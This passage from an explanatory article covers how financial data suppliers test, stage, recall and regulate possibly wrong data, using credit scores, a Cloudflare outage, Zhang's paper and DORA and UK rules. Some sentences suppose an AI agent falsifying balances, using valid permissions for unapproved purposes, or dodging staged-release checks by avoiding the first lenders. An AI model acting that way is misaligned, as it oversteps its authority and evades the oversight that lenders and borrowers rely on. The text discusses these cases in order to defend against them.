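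The supplier could also measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It could add, say, 50 false corrections to the queue each month and remove any that the reviewers approved before they took effect. If the reviewers caught 40, the supplier could estimate that they stop about 80% of similar errors. The test is useful only if the planted errors are as plausible as real ones. Zhang recommends planting faults this way to test automated checks.

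### Staged release

In a staged release, a supplier sends new data or software to a few recipients first and watches for problems before sending it to the rest. This limits the damage from an obvious failure, but it may not reveal a small error.

If the credit-score supplier gave a new formula to five of its 500 lenders for a day, they would use it for about 167 applications. That sample would have an 80% chance of revealing a drop of about 22 points in the average score, according to the formula for detecting a shift in an average. To have the same chance of detecting a three-point drop, the supplier would need to test the new formula with about 50 lenders for a week.

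Running the old and new formulas on the same applicants is a much better test. If someone has cut the points for each year of credit history from 12 to 11, every applicant loses one point per year of history, and differences between applicants no longer hide the change. This works well for formulas because the supplier knows what a new version is supposed to change, but less well for balances, because millions of them change every month for legitimate reasons.

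Staging offers little protection against a targeted change. If an agent alters 20 scores that go to one car lender, that lender has only a 1% chance of being among the first five. An agent that knew which lenders were in the first group could also avoid them, so the supplier should choose them at random and keep the list from the agent.

The delay matters more when the data has to be fresh, as with Cloudflare's bot data. If Cloudflare had tried each new file on 1% of its network for five minutes, its automated test would probably have caught the November 2025 crash before the file reached the rest. Most of the network would then have used data up to ten minutes old instead of five. That seems a small drawback compared with an outage of about three hours, though a company trying to stop a fraud in progress might disagree. Cloudflare would also have needed to test the scores themselves to find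 the false scores of zero.

### Recall

A supplier that finds bad data has to stop sending it, restore the correct values, tell the recipients and help them fix any decisions they based on the bad data. The supplier can do this only if it kept the right records beforehand.

It needs to keep old versions with two dates, the date a value describes and the date someone entered it. For example, an agent wrongly changes the borrower's June balance, and the supplier finds the error in August:

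| Date entered | June balance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | $1,200 | Bank's file |
| 12 June | $1,900 | Agent's correction |
| 20 August | $1,200 | Supplier reverses the correction |

A database that overwrites old values would keep only the last row. With all three rows, an investigator can see that when the borrower applied for a car loan on 15 June, the supplier's records showed that she owed $1,900. Her score was therefore 644.5 instead of 662, and the lender refused her.

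Rollback means returning data to an earlier version. Cloudflare's engineers began working on a rollback at 13:37 and, after testing the old file, sent it to the whole network at 14:30. According to Prince, they had to put the file into the distribution queue by hand and restart the proxy. This was still a fairly easy case, because the old file could completely replace the new one.

The credit-score supplier can't restore its whole database to 11 June, because that would erase ten weeks of correct updates. It has to find and reverse only the bad entries, and the log of procedures helps with this. Zhang reports that attempts to undo agents' work fail mostly because they don't identify the right state to restore. Restoring the database would also leave any copies in files and other services unchanged.

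Next, the supplier needs a register of which version it sent to whom. Suppose the register shows that three lenders received the score of 644.5. The supplier doesn't know their cut-offs, so its notice should give both the wrong score and the right one. A lender with a cut-off of 640 would find that its decision doesn't change, while the car lender would find that it should have approved her.

Searching the register for the borrower's name would still miss a fourth lender that had bought a list of everyone who scored 660 or above, because the error would have kept her off that list. Zhang points out that a result can depend on records it doesn't contain, so the supplier should log what each customer asked for as well as what it sent them.

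The register also covers only the supplier's own customers, who may have passed the data on. AI systems can keep repeating an old value even when the correction is available. In one study cited by Zhang, systems that look up stored documents gave outdated values 15% to 40% of the time when they had to answer. A fixed rule that newer facts replace older ones reduced that rate to about zero.

Decisions based on bad data are the hardest part to repair. An invitation to apply again may reach a rejected borrower too late, and a lender that approved an unsound borrower because of an inflated score can't simply take the money back. Compensation is often the only remedy. The $100 million settlement over Equifax's wrong scores comes to about $25 for each person affected, before legal costs, and the court gave it preliminary approval more than four years after the error.

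A full history can also conflict with laws that require companies to delete personal data. Zhang suggests recording that a deletion took place, so that the system can mark anything calculated from the deleted data as impossible to check.

### What a database should tell an agent

Zhang mainly argues that an agent's reliability depends partly on the database it uses. Even a very capable model can't detect that a result is incomplete or out of date unless the database marks it as such.

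In the paper's example, a user asks how many accounts were reachable from a particular account during March, according to the records as they stood on 1 March. The database finds 343 but returns only the first 100 rows. An agent that counts the rows will answer 100. Zhang proposes that the database describe, with every result, which version it read, how complete the result is and what evidence supports it. A separate program could then reject "100" and accept "343" before the user saw either.

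The description also shows what remains uncertain. If 12 of the 100 visible accounts meet some further condition, the other 243 might or might not meet it, so the true number is between 12 and

12 + (343 − 100) = 255

On 10 March, someone corrects an error in the records. The system then marks the saved answer as possibly out of date, so that nobody reuses it in a fraud report without checking it.

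The paper proposes a framework and a list of open problems but doesn't test a complete system. The approach is much better at catching an agent that misreads data than one that falsifies it. Zhang states that the method can certify only claims about the database, not claims about the world, so a falsified balance would pass. The description could still help by showing that the figure came from an agent's correction rather than from the bank, as long as the agent couldn't alter the program that writes the description.

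### Do the rules cover wrong data?

European and British financial regulators have begun to oversee some shared suppliers directly. Their public statements are mostly about keeping services running, but the legal texts also cover some kinds of incorrect data.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Its definition of an incident includes harm to the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data", according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)595*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets narrower rules for deciding which incidents are serious enough to report. A company assessing damage to integrity considers whether there was "non-authorised modification" that made data inaccurate or incomplete. This clearly covers an intruder's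 edit, but it may not cover a mistake by an agent with write access. Lawyers could also dispute whether it covers an agent that used a valid permission for a purpose nobody approved.

A small error could also fall below the other thresholds. An incident that affects critical services generally counts as major if it meets two of them, though a stricter rule applies to malicious intrusions. Suppose a three-point drop in scores lasts nine months at one lender. It passes the 24-hour threshold for duration, but it changes only about 1.2% of loan decisions, and the thresholds for affected clients and transactions include one of 10%. If the lender counts only the applicants it wrongly refused, it would need another reason to report the error, such as press coverage.

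In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 suppliers as critical under DORA. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) consists mainly of cloud, telecoms and IT companies, but it also includes two major sellers of financial data, Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk. ESMA says the oversight is meant to ensure that the suppliers' services are resilient. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The first annual report under DORA attributed about a third of IT failures to suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*), but that figure can't include errors that no company noticed.

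The British rules use broader language. The FCA's *Critical Third Parties Instrument 2024* (2024) defines disruption to include a service "not performing as intended as a whole or in part". A risk platform that sends out wrong figures would fit, whether or not anyone authorised the change, but only serious disruption counts as an incident. The definition also covers serious harm to the integrity of data, but only if the data belongs to the supplier's customers, which may exclude prices or scores the supplier produces itself.

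| Rule | Outage | Wrong data after an unauthorised change | Wrong data after an authorised mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, definition of an incident | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if it compromises the security of the system |
| DORA, test for loss of data | Yes, if data becomes unavailable | Yes | Probably not |
| UK, definition of an incident | If serious | If serious | If it seriously disrupts the service |

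The British rules also come closer to Clark and Wilson, because they regulate changes before anything goes wrong. A supplier must ensure that any change to a critical service is "appropriately risk-assessed, recorded, tested, verified and approved" beforehand. This would include an AI agent's change to a formula, but probably not an ordinary edit to one customer's record. The rule doesn't require the approver to be different from the author of the change, or to be a person.

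Britain's first four critical third parties were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, whose designations took effect in July 2026. The regulators' oversight is "limited to the resilience of the services they provide", according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury added five more companies, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, which runs the Aladdin risk platform, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

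Financial companies remain responsible for managing their other suppliers. The European Banking Authority published new guidelines on this in September 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains that they cover services other than IT, so they are a poor fit for data that arrives electronically. Neither the EU nor the British list of critical suppliers includes Equifax, Experian or TransUnion. If a lender wants its credit bureau to separate the writing of changes from their approval, or to keep a register for recalls, it may therefore have to ask for this in the contract.
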